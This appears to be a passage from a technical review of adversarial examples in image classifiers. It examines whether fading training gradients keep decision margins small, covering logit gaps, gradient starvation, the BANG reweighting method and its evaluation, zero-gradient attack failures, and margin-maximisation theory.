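The experiment shows that changing the objective can help. It is much weaker evidence that architecture matters less, because all four networks were small and classified the same digits. It also suggests a fault other than stalling. Gu and Rigazio thought the objective needed an added term that rewards flatness, whereas Rozsa and colleagues thought the existing loss would enlarge the margins if correctly classified examples kept contributing to it.

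### Small logit gaps

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) emphasize the logit gap. For each wrong class, they again estimate the smallest successful perturbation by dividing the gap by the rate at which the perturbation closes it. On MNIST test images, the estimate was accurate when the required perturbation was small. When they replaced the rate with its average over the dataset, the gap alone still predicted much of the variation between images.

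Under FGSM and PGD, the error rate rose roughly in proportion to ε, with exponents between 0.9 and 1.3, for linear classifiers, deep networks and even a network trained on shuffled labels. The proposed explanation is that gaps between the top two logits are about equally common at every value near zero, so doubling a tiny ε doubles the number of images whose predicted class it can change. On ImageNet, an ε of a fifth of one 8-bit step added 10 to 25 percentage points of error.

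Independent random logits have the same distribution of small gaps, and Cubuk and colleagues state that the gap statistics do not change significantly during training. If so, the pattern can be explained without a special failure of training. But the pattern describes only the most fragile images, so it doesn't explain why an image with a large gap should also have an adversarial example nearby, as stalling is meant to.

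Cubuk and colleagues also tried to widen the gaps, and their method happens to test something close to stalling. They added a penalty on the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is high when the network is undecided. With two classes and their penalty strength of 4.5, the penalty adds 0.20 to the pull of 0.01 at $p_y$ = 0.99, making it about 21 times as strong. At $p_y$ = 0.10 it cancels nearly all of the pull of 0.90, because it pushes towards whichever class is already ahead. The penalty therefore shifts the emphasis from examples the network gets wrong to those it gets right.

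On MNIST, the penalty reduced the number of small gaps and made the network more accurate under attacks that used its own gradients, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy under attacks made without access to the network. We would expect these results if the gaps had grown but the margins hadn't, or if the gradients had become less useful to the attack. The penalty also reinforces wrong answers, so it doesn't test stalling in isolation, but it shows that a stronger training signal on correct examples can widen the gaps and still leave the network vulnerable.

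### Training signals that fade too early

Once a linear classifier gets a point right, that point's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially fast. Nar and Sastry (2019) noted this in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, which applied an engineering requirement called persistency of excitation to neural networks. Engineers who estimate a machine's unknown parameters from its behaviour need input signals that keep varying. If the signals die away too soon, the prediction error can reach zero while the estimates are still wrong.

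Nar and Sastry's analysis resembles stalling but differs in which points stop influencing training. In their analysis, points far from the boundary stop mattering, and the nearest ones determine its final position. They attributed small margins to these nearest points, which may vary in too few directions.

Take a linear classifier that has to separate the points (30, 10) and (28, 10). The second coordinate is always 10, so it can't help to tell the classes apart. The best boundary is the vertical line at 29, with a margin of 1. Each gradient step, however, adds a multiple of one point to the weights and subtracts a multiple of the other, and unless the two multiples are equal, some of the second coordinate remains. After long training on the cross-entropy loss, the classifier uses this coordinate as a substitute for part of its offset. The boundary tilts by 71 degrees and the margin drops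 to 0.33. Nar and Sastry's general bound is

$$\text{margin} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

where γ is the best possible margin, $B$ is the classifier's offset once its weights are scaled so that the two classes' scores are at least 2 apart, and the $\Delta_k$ are the coordinates that never vary among the nearest points. In the example, γ = 1, $B$ = −0.29 and the only Δ is 10.

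The result is the kind of tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described, but here the tilt arises because the training data never vary in the direction that an attacker would use. It doesn't require overfitting, and it doesn't require stalling either, because both points keep influencing the boundary throughout training.

Nar and Sastry found that, on a two-dimensional task, a small network trained with squared error had a wider margin than one trained with cross-entropy for all six random starts they showed. The advantage didn't carry over to a four-layer network trained to separate CIFAR-10 photographs of horses and planes, where neither loss gave large margins on test images.

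When they then perturbed only the network's input during training, the margins of the training images increased substantially, but there was no matching increase for the test images. Perturbing every layer increased both. This suggests that stalling is not a complete explanation, since a method that stopped training images from getting stuck could still leave test images vulnerable.

*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) suggests that strengthening the training signal on correctly classified examples may be the wrong remedy. Nar and colleagues trained networks on the difference between the scores of two images from opposite classes. A logarithmic loss, which keeps falling as this difference grows, gives linear classifiers the widest margin. It failed to give networks a large margin in input space, because small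 changes in the input can cause large changes in the last hidden layer, so the classes can be far apart in that layer even when the input margin is small.

They had more success with a loss that penalises the squared distance of the difference from 1. Its gradient is zero when the difference is 1 and changes sign above that, so training stops more completely than with cross-entropy. Yet PGD failed to find adversarial examples for most training and test images in a two-class CIFAR-10 task. If this result holds against other attacks, it suggests that limiting how much the loss rewards steepness can matter more than maintaining the gradient.

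### Gradient starvation

The shrinking gradient can also determine which features a network learns. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where learning frequent features leaves too little gradient to learn rarer ones. Once a network can classify an image by one feature, $1-p_y$ is small, and little gradient remains for learning any other feature of that image.

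*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a narrow vertical gap separates the classes, the network relies on the horizontal coordinate alone. Its loss is nearly zero, although the boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

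The paper defines starvation by comparing networks at the end of training. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature makes the network respond less to the other. The proof of this covers two overlapping features in a very wide network that stays close to linear in its weights during training, much as in the lazy training discussed earlier.

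As a remedy, the paper replaces weight decay with spectral decoupling, a penalty on the squared logits. On CIFAR-10, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.05 from 30.1% to 67.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the gain was smaller, from 14.3% to 24.9%. These figures come from PGD alone, so stronger attacks might reduce them.

The penalty keeps the logits small, so correctly classified images continue to influence training noticeably, which is the remedy suggested in the stalling argument. But the penalty also discourages steepness and changes how features compete during training, and these effects can't be separated using the accuracy figures. Unlike stalling, starvation offers a reason for the boundary to settle close to the data, which is that the network has ignored features that would have allowed a wider margin.

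### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Stalling cannot explain all adversarial examples, because random networks have them before any training. Several measurements could help determine how much stalling adds in trained networks.

| Measurement | If stalling is the main cause | If another account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a training image's margin after the network first gets the image right | The margin levels off as the pull fades | With overfitting and tilting, the margin keeps shrinking |
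| Keep the pull strong for a random half of the correctly classified training images | That half ends up with wider margins | If shared weights dominate, both halves change alike |
| Keep the pull strong for all correctly classified images | Margins widen along with the logit gaps | If the logits only scale up, the gaps widen and the margins don't |
| Remove the easiest feature from the training images and keep the ordinary loss | Margins change little | With starvation, the network learns other features and margins can widen |

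Choosing the half at random matters because difficult images tend to keep a strong pull and stay close to the boundary anyway. Comparing images with strong and weak pulls in an ordinary network could therefore make the stalling explanation look false even if it were true.

Rozsa and colleagues tested the third of these predictions with BANG, which enlarges the contributions of examples with small gradients. FGSM succeeded much less often against the resulting networks, but most of its failures occurred because the loss gradient was zero at every pixel. Therefore, only attacks that don't rely on that gradient can show whether the margins grew.

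## Testing evolutionary stalling by rebalancing gradients

If correctly classified images stay close to the decision boundary because their gradients shrink, enlarging those gradients should move the boundary away from the images. Rozsa and colleagues designed Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG) to enlarge them. It uses no adversarial examples and adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

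### How BANG changes a training step

Ordinary training calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, and averages the results. BANG gives some examples more influence on that average. For a given layer, let $G_i$ be the Euclidean length of the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the layer's output, and let $G_{\max}$ be the largest such length in the batch. BANG multiplies the example's contribution to that layer's weight update by

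$$s_i = \left(\frac{G_{\max}}{G_i}\right)^{q_i}, \qquad q_i = b\left(1-\frac{G_i}{G_{\max}}\right)$$

The balancing parameter $b$ sets how strongly BANG evens out the batch, and $b = 0$ gives ordinary training. The example with the largest gradient has an exponent of 0 and a factor of 1, so its contribution stays the same. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $L_i$, the layer's weights $w$ then change in proportion to

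$$\beta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w}$$

where β simply rescales the learning rate.

With $b = 0.8$, an example whose gradient is 1% of the batch maximum has an exponent of 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792. Its gradient is multiplied by $100^{0.792}$, or about 38, which raises it from 1% to 38% of the maximum. A gradient at 50% of the maximum is multiplied by only 1.3. One at a millionth of the maximum is multiplied by about 63,000, which still leaves it at 6%.

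BANG uses these factors only to calculate weight updates. Each layer passes the original gradient to the layer below, so the factors don't multiply from layer to layer. Because the same image can have a different factor in each layer, BANG is not equivalent to giving the image a larger weight in the loss.

The boost is also relative to the rest of the batch. Suppose a digit classifier gets 0.8% of its training images wrong late in training. About 60% of batches of 64 images contain no mistakes. The largest gradient in such a batch may be small, and BANG only brings the other gradients closer to it, so BANG slows the fading but doesn't stop it.

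### The hot/cold attack

Rozsa and colleagues tested their networks with FGSM and with an attack from an earlier paper. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, called it the hot/cold approach because it moves an image towards a "hot" target class and away from its present, "cold" class. If $z_t$ is the target's logit and $z_y$ the present class's logit, the attack follows the direction

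$$|z_t|\,\nabla z_t - z_y\,\nabla z_y$$

For the image of the 3 with logits of 5 for "3" and 3 for "8", this direction is three times the gradient of the "8" logit minus five times the gradient of the "3" logit. The attack takes longer and longer steps in this direction until the network's classification changes, then searches between the last two steps for the smallest step that changes it. In the BANG experiments, the target was always the class with the second-highest logit.

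Rozsa and colleagues describe this attack as non-gradient-based, but it does use gradients of the logits. It doesn't use the loss gradient, so it can still work when that gradient is zero.

They ran FGSM similarly, with no fixed ε. They counted an attack as successful if any step along the FGSM direction changed the network's answer while keeping pixel values within their valid range. Some of the resulting perturbations are therefore far too large to be adversarial in the usual sense.

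### Results on digits and small photographs

Rozsa and colleagues used LeNet, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, for MNIST. They used a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers for CIFAR-10. In early runs, BANG made LeNet overfit and give very confident answers even when wrong, so they added dropout to both networks, for ordinary training as well as for BANG.

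The table compares one normally trained network with two BANG networks for each dataset. "Change" is the largest change an attack makes to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the successful attacks.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | FGSM success | FGSM change | Hot/cold success | Hot/cold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 99.16% | 90.3% | 0.16 | 99.5% | 0.48 |
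| MNIST, BANG, $b$ = 0.815 | 99.22% | 1.7% | 0.02 | 94.2% | 0.79 |
| MNIST, BANG, $b$ = 0.78 | 99.32% | 4.5% | 0.03 | 99.0% | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 79.59% | 96.5% | 0.016 | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, BANG, $b$ = 0.855 | 79.26% | 34.3% | 0.016 | 95.9% | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, BANG, $b$ = 0.805 | 80.43% | 45.9% | 0.008 | 96.2% | 0.30 |

With BANG, FGSM still worked on only 1.7% of images on the MNIST network, and these were probably the most fragile ones. FGSM's average change fell from 0.16 to 0.02, but the second average covers only those images, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that BANG made the network easier to fool.

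The BANG networks in the table come from a search over 13 values of $b$ and 13 values of β for each dataset, with one training run per combination. Some combinations lowered accuracy, and the gains from others are small. The most accurate MNIST network in the table correctly classifies 16 more images out of 10,000 than the normally trained one, which could easily be chance with 169 networks to choose from. The settings also didn't carry over between datasets. For CIFAR-10, Rozsa and colleagues used smaller values of β and higher values of $b$, and halved $b$ for misclassified images because this improved robustness.

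They also tested random noise, which doesn't depend on any attack. For each dataset, they took 1,000 test images that a normally trained network and a BANG network both classified correctly at every stage of training they checked, and made 1,000 noisy copies of each image at each noise level. On MNIST, the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.39. At the end of training, it changed the normally trained network's answers about 20% of the time and the BANG network's only 3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 changed their answers 46.0% and 39.1% of the time, a much smaller difference.

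The noise results during training only partly fit the stalling argument. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network did not become more resistant to noise as training went on, which is what we would expect if its boundaries had stalled. But the normally trained MNIST network did become more resistant, even though it had classified all these images correctly from the first check onwards. Either its boundaries kept moving away from images it already classified correctly, or its resistance to noise improved for some other reason.

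The fine-tuning results are another problem for the argument. If ordinary training leaves images stuck near the boundary, switching to BANG afterwards should increase their distance from it. Rozsa and colleagues tried this and found that the fine-tuned networks were much less robust than those trained with BANG from the start. They gave no figures, so the fine-tuning may have been too short.

But fine-tuning can change how a trained LeNet responds near its training images. In the hot/cold paper, Rozsa and colleagues fine-tuned LeNets on hot/cold examples, including some pushed slightly beyond the point where the answer changed. The error rate on a held-out set of altered digits fell from 64.2% to 14.9%. The attack targeted the networks as they were before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how well the fine-tuned networks would resist a new attack. It does suggest that BANG fine-tuning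 failed more because of BANG than because LeNets can't change late in training.

### Why FGSM had no gradient to follow

Rozsa and colleagues reported that a loss gradient of zero at every pixel caused almost all FGSM failures on the MNIST networks and most of those on the CIFAR-10 networks. On the MNIST network where FGSM had a success rate of 1.7%, it therefore had no direction to follow for nearly 98% of the images.

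To see where the zeros could come from, write the loss gradient in terms of the logits:

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla z_k$$

Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ below 1 up to 1. With two classes, the computed probability of the correct class is therefore exactly 1 once the logit gap passes about 17. The computed loss and the first term of the gradient then become zero.

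This alone doesn't make the whole gradient zero. The format stores numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1, so the small probabilities $p_k$ remain nonzero. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and can still follow the remaining terms, although doing so only raises the other logits and no longer lowers the correct one. Every entry is zero only if the other probabilities also round to zero, which requires a gap of roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats the very smallest numbers.

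Rozsa and colleagues did not report their networks' logits, but there is good reason to expect large gaps between them. In the two-class example where each training step updates the gap $g$ directly, a large gap grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-g}$ under ordinary training. With $b = 0.8$ and a constant batch maximum, BANG changes this to about $e^{-0.2g}$. Each unit of growth takes about 1.2 times as many steps as the one before, compared with 2.7 times for ordinary training. If the maximum rate is one unit per step, 10,000 steps give a gap of about 9 with ordinary training and 38 with BANG. A higher $b$ makes the gap grow faster, which fits the finding that FGSM succeeded less often as $b$ increased.

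The success of the hot/cold attack also helps locate the source of FGSM's zero gradients. Hot/cold sends its signal back through the same layers as FGSM, so it would also have failed if those layers had blocked the gradient (for example, because all the ReLUs in one layer were off). It succeeded on at least 94% of the images in the networks above. The zeros must therefore arise mainly at the softmax and the loss, or because the signal leaving them is so small that it becomes zero before reaching the pixels.

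Defensive distillation had already failed in this way. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of a distilled network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. They divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, which restored the gradient. With two smaller changes to an existing attack, they could then make the network classify 96.4% of MNIST digits as a chosen wrong class by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. Rozsa and colleagues cited this paper to argue that distillation was no substitute for BANG, but they did not report trying the same rescaling on their own networks.

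Networks with no defence at all can have the same problem. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that many images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. When the loss was that small, they got better results by lowering the loss for the second most likely class, $t$. If the network is almost certain of class $y$, the gradient of this new loss is close to

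$$\nabla z_y - \nabla z_t$$

and no longer contains a vanishing factor. On one normally trained CIFAR-10 network, repeating the failed attacks with the new loss lowered accuracy under FGSM at ε = 4/255 from 28.7% to 9.9%. The correction mattered more for a network trained without weight decay, as we would expect if large weights had inflated the logits.

### Whether the margins grew

The average change the hot/cold attack needed rose from 0.48 to 0.79 on the MNIST network with $b$ = 0.815, and from 0.07 to as much as 0.30 on CIFAR-10. The changes were also larger on a perceptual measure that aligns the original and adversarial images, compares their brightness, contrast and structure, and gives identical images a score of 1. The average score for hot/cold examples fell from 0.75 to 0.49 on that MNIST network, and from 0.97 to 0.80 on the CIFAR-10 network with $b$ = 0.805. Zero gradients can't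 explain why the attack needed larger changes. Larger logits can't explain it by themselves either, because multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the attack's direction or the decision boundary.

However, the attack gives only a loose upper limit on an image's margin. On the normally trained MNIST network, it needed an average change of 0.48, while FGSM needed 0.16 on the 90% of images where it succeeded. On CIFAR-10, hot/cold needed more than four times as large a change as FGSM. It needs more because it changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so a few pixels change a lot, while FGSM spreads the change evenly. Hot/cold also tries only one direction for each image. If BANG makes the logits curve more, that direction may lead less directly to the boundary, and the attack will then need larger changes even if the boundary hasn't moved.

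The hot/cold attack also failed on about 5% of images for some BANG networks, even though it could change the images by any amount. These failures suggest a weakness in the attack, as with DeepFool on the tent networks.

The noise results are better evidence of larger margins because they don't depend on an attacker's choice of direction. If the boundaries were flat and all the images were equally sensitive, error rates of 20% and 3% under the strongest MNIST noise would correspond to Euclidean margins of 0.33 and 0.74. Real images differ greatly in sensitivity, so these figures are only a rough guide. Random noise can also miss the directions an attacker would use. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on noise gave almost no protection against FGSM.

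Even if the margins grew, rebalancing may not be the reason. BANG's factors are never below 1, so its weight updates tend to be larger than those of ordinary training. On MNIST, β was also at least 1. Rozsa and colleagues compared BANG only with networks trained at the standard learning rate, so the benefit could come partly from larger steps. To rule this out, they would have needed a comparison in which every example's contribution grew by the same factor.

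### Has anyone broken BANG?

In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) list the BANG paper among four defence papers and say that others soon broke these defences. They cite four papers for this without saying which attack broke which defence. One, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from a 2018 conference, but BANG was not among them. Another, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), tested three defences that combine several classifiers or detectors, and doesn't cite the BANG paper. A third, by Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen, is about breaking an adversarially trained network, according to its title.

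Li and colleagues did not attack BANG themselves either. Their experiments cover 13 other defences, all from 2018 or 2019. No independent test of BANG seems to have been published, so the claim that someone broke it lacks support, and so does any claim that it withstands strong attacks.

Their attack would have been a useful test because it doesn't need the network's gradients. It draws many random perturbations around an image, checks which ones bring the network closer to an error, and shifts the centre of the next draw towards them. It fooled six of the 13 defended networks on every image, and five more on over 90% of images. On a BANG network, though, the attack would have to use the logits directly. It measures progress by the difference between two log-probabilities. This difference equals the logit gap, but it can't be computed from the probabilities if one of them has rounded to zero.

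An attacker could also avoid BANG's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes this test for defensive distillation. The attacker keeps changing the image until the wrong class's logit on the ordinary network exceeds all the others by a chosen margin. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all such examples transferred once the margin reached about 20. For a distilled network, all of them transferred, but only once the margin reached 40. The same paper suggests that a repaired FGSM may be unreliable. FGSM failed even after the researchers divided the distilled network's logits to restore its gradient, while their own attack succeeded on every image.

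### Reweighting by distance

BANG uses the size of an example's gradient as a proxy for its distance from the boundary, which can lead it to favor the wrong examples. Of two correctly classified images, the one with the larger logit gap usually gets the larger scaling factor, although it may already be farther from the boundary. The stalling argument suggests giving the largest factors to correctly classified images that are still close to the boundary.

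Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues later did something closer to this in geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training. They counted how many PGD steps it took to make the network misclassify each training image, and gave more weight to images that needed fewer steps. Unlike BANG, their method trains on adversarial examples, so it doesn't test whether reweighting alone is enough. They reported large gains in accuracy under PGD. In 2021, Dorjan Hitaj and colleagues found that multiplying the logits by a constant before running PGD made the attack much more successful against these networks, so part of the apparent gain had come from the scale of the logits.

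## How the distance to the decision boundary changes during training

According to the stalling argument, a training image stays about as close to the decision boundary as it was when the network first classified it correctly. Experiments with BANG test this only indirectly, by changing the training and attacking the finished network. A more direct test is to measure the distance to the boundary during training. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues did this after every epoch in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), and believed they were the first to do so.

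### Margins after every epoch

Mickisch and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected networks with the cross-entropy loss and estimated the margins of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Before training, almost every image was very close to the boundary, as expected from the theorems about random networks. The average margin jumped during the first epoch. After that it fell, quickly at first and then more slowly, and it never returned to its peak. This was true of both the Euclidean and the maximum measure.

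The distance to the decision boundary fell clearly for a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, and slightly but visibly for a fully connected network on MNIST. Mickisch and colleagues say they saw the same on CIFAR-10, but their paper gives no results for it.

Training and test images had almost the same margins throughout training, which makes it easier to extend the stalling argument to test images.

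Neither overfitting nor limited network size explains the fall in margins well. Margins fell while the test error was still improving, and overfitting should have stopped that improvement. The networks were also large enough to have larger margins. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each batch with PGD examples, the same architectures kept most of their margin on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the average margin rose during adversarial training and became nearly twice as large as after normal training, with an error rate still close to the best possible.

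A network can get better at classifying new images while its boundary moves closer to them. This is consistent with *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024), which found that large margins often do not go with low test error.

### How DeepFool estimates a margin

Nobody can compute the exact margin of a large network in a reasonable time, so Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool. This attack replaces each class score with its straight-line approximation at the current image. If $y$ is the network's present answer, the approximate distance to the boundary with class $k$ is

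$$d_k = \frac{|f_k - f_y|}{\lVert \nabla f_k - \nabla f_y\rVert_2}$$

DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance, moves the image straight to the estimated boundary with that class, recomputes the approximation and repeats until the predicted class changes. If the two scores differ by 2 and the difference of their gradients has length 10, the first step has length 0.2. This step ends on the boundary and gives the correct distance if the scores are linear, but with curved scores DeepFool may take several steps and follow an indirect path to the boundary.

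Any change that alters the network's answer is at least as long as the margin, so DeepFool gives an upper bound on the margin. A falling estimate could mean that the boundary has moved closer, or only that DeepFool has become better at finding it. Mickisch and colleagues recommended checking their results with other attacks and with formal methods that give lower bounds. DeepFool also failed on some images, so they added random noise to these and tried again.

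Their distance estimates may contain an error, but it can't explain why the estimates fell during training. They describe the scores $f_k$ as softmax probabilities, which flatten out as the network becomes more confident. With two classes and exactly linear logits, a DeepFool step based on probabilities is too long by a factor of $\sinh(g)/g$, where $g$ is the logit gap. This factor is 1.8 for a gap of 2 and 15 for a gap of 5. If they did use probabilities, growing confidence would have pushed their estimates up.

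### Stalling with a moving boundary

The stalling argument is therefore wrong if taken literally, because the boundary keeps moving. Mickisch and colleagues didn't follow individual images from the epoch in which the network first classified them correctly, so the distance for a single image could change differently from the average. But their average includes every image, correctly classified or not, and the misclassified images were already much closer to the boundary than the others, so they had little distance to lose. Once the error rate is low, most of the fall in average distance must come from images that the network classifies correctly.

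A weaker version of the argument remains plausible. Mickisch and colleagues suggested that the loss penalizes mistakes, so training moves the boundary towards images that are still misclassified. A correctly classified image nearby does little to prevent this if its contribution to the gradient has become small.

The pull also does not have to return as the boundary approaches the image, because it depends on the logit gap. In a nearly linear network, the margin is about the gap divided by the slope. If the gap grows from 4 to 8 while the slope grows from 8 to 40, the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. Meanwhile, the loss on the image, which is the only measure that training uses, improves from 0.018 to 0.0003.

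This version also fits the results of adversarial training. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on an unaltered image and 0.30 on its PGD copy, the copy has a pull of 0.70, so points near the image keep influencing the weights. But non-robust features would explain the same results. A network that keeps learning useful but fragile features should become more accurate while its margins shrink, and adversarial training should discourage it from using those features. Recording the gap and the slope along with the margin would show whether margins fall because slopes grow, but both explanations allow for that.

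### Waiting for the widest margin

Margins might still recover if training went on for long enough. For linear classifiers, there is a proof that something like this happens. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression without an offset or weight decay, on data that a linear boundary can separate. They proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

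$$w(t) = \hat w\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction that gives the widest Euclidean margin and, for almost all datasets, ρ(t) stays bounded. The first term keeps growing, so in the end it determines the direction of the weights.

An image whose score in favour of its class is $s$ pulls on the boundary with a strength of about $e^{-s}$. If two images have scores of 5 and 10, the first pulls about 148 times as hard as the second. Once the weights have doubled in length, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. All the pulls get weaker, but a growing share of the total comes from the images nearest the boundary, and this moves the boundary towards the position with the widest margin.

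BANG would weaken this effect in a linear classifier. With $b$ = 0.8, the near image's pull would be about 2.8 times as strong as the distant image's, instead of 148 times. So evening out the pulls is not obviously the right way to widen margins.

The margin approaches its maximum slowly. The shortfall shrinks as $1/\ln t$, while the loss shrinks as $1/t$. The shortfall at step 1,000 halves by step one million and halves again by step one trillion. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) gives the same rate for larger steps of constant size.

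In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that, with the exponential loss, enlarging the steps as the gradients vanish improves the rate to $\ln t/\sqrt t$. Going from 1,000 steps to a million then reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 16 instead of 2. Vanishing gradients therefore do slow a linear classifier's progress, much as the stalling argument claims. But this remedy enlarges the whole update, so the images nearest the boundary still contribute most to it.

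When a linear classifier has an offset, gradient descent can approach a boundary whose margin is narrower than the widest possible. Soudry and colleagues point out that the offset acts like the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, and that gradient descent then widens the margin in this enlarged space. This explains Nar and Sastry's classifier for the points (30, 10) and (28, 10). The boundary with the widest margin in the enlarged space has a margin of only 0.33 in the original plane, where 1 was possible. Longer training only brings the classifier's margin closer to 0.33.

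The optimiser also affects the margin. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, did not reach the widest margin in one of Soudry and colleagues' small examples even after two million epochs.

The theorem in "The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the ReLUs have stopped switching on or off. The paper also describes a convolutional network that was trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs and kept improving very slowly. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and its error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights made the network assign higher probability to its remaining wrong answers. The experiment did not measure the network's margins in input space.

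### Training a network until its loss is 10⁻⁸⁸²

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to whole networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks without offsets are homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Scaling up all the weights increases the logit gaps without moving the boundary, so Lyu and Li used a normalised margin, which is the smallest logit gap on any training image divided by the $L$-th power of the length of the weight vector.

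They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training image correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The proof for ReLU networks assumes infinitely small steps. The direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin (a KKT point), though such a point need not be the maximum.

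The normalised margin $\bar\gamma$ is a logit gap measured after rescaling the network, not a distance in input space. If β is the fastest rate at which the rescaled network's logit gaps can change with the input, every training image is at least $\bar\gamma/\beta$ from the decision boundary. This lower bound increases only if $\bar\gamma$ grows proportionally faster than β.

Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. They raised the learning rate as the loss fell and rewrote the calculation so that tiny losses would not round to zero.

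| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Lyu and Li attacked the network at each of these five points with Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack. Up to epoch 935, longer training made the network more robust on both training and test images. The last 9,000 epochs added little or no robustness at some perturbation sizes, even though the normalised margin more than doubled. On test images, the five versions were almost equally robust to perturbations shorter than about 0.2. Lyu and Li suggested that β was growing too, which would explain why robustness grew more slowly than the normalised margin.

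Lyu and Li's learning-rate schedule compensates for the fading gradients without favouring any image, so the experiment is a fairly good test of whether fading alone keeps margins small. Restoring the size of the updates helped, but robustness improved only modestly even though the normalised margin grew 21-fold. The results don't contradict those of Mickisch and colleagues, because Lyu and Li first measured robustness at epoch 38, when the loss was already 10⁻¹⁰, and would have missed an earlier fall in robustness.

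*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images peaks midway through adversarial training and then declines.

### Robust networks that training does not find

For a linear classifier without an offset, the largest normalised margin is also the widest margin in input space. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that a network with the largest normalised margin can have a margin in input space far narrower than the widest possible. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on $m$ images with $d$ pixels each, where every image has length √d and any two are nearly at right angles.

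A robust network for such data is easy to build with one hidden unit per training image. If the images are exactly at right angles, let unit $j$ compute

$$\max\Big(0,\; \frac{2\,x_j\cdot x}{d} - 1\Big)$$

and let its output count towards the class of $x_j$. The expression after the comma is 1 for the unit's own image and −1 for all the others. A perturbation of length √d/4 changes it by at most 0.5, so the right unit stays on, the others stay off, and the network's answer doesn't change.

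Gradient descent with infinitely small steps doesn't find this robust network. If it brings the loss to zero, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point, and Vardi and colleagues showed that every KKT point is fragile. With balanced classes, whatever the network's width, some single perturbation reverses the network's answer on every training image when it is added to the images of one class and subtracted from those of the other. Its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$, so if $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, the length stays bounded while the robust network's margins grow as $\sqrt{d}$.

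The perturbation is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $y_i$ is the label, 1 or −1. With equally many images in each class, this is the direction from one class average to the other, which is also the weight vector of the nearest centroid classifier. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so the same one fools every two-layer network that gradient descent might reach. In this setting, therefore, Goodfellow and colleagues were right that one linear classifier explains why many networks make the same errors.

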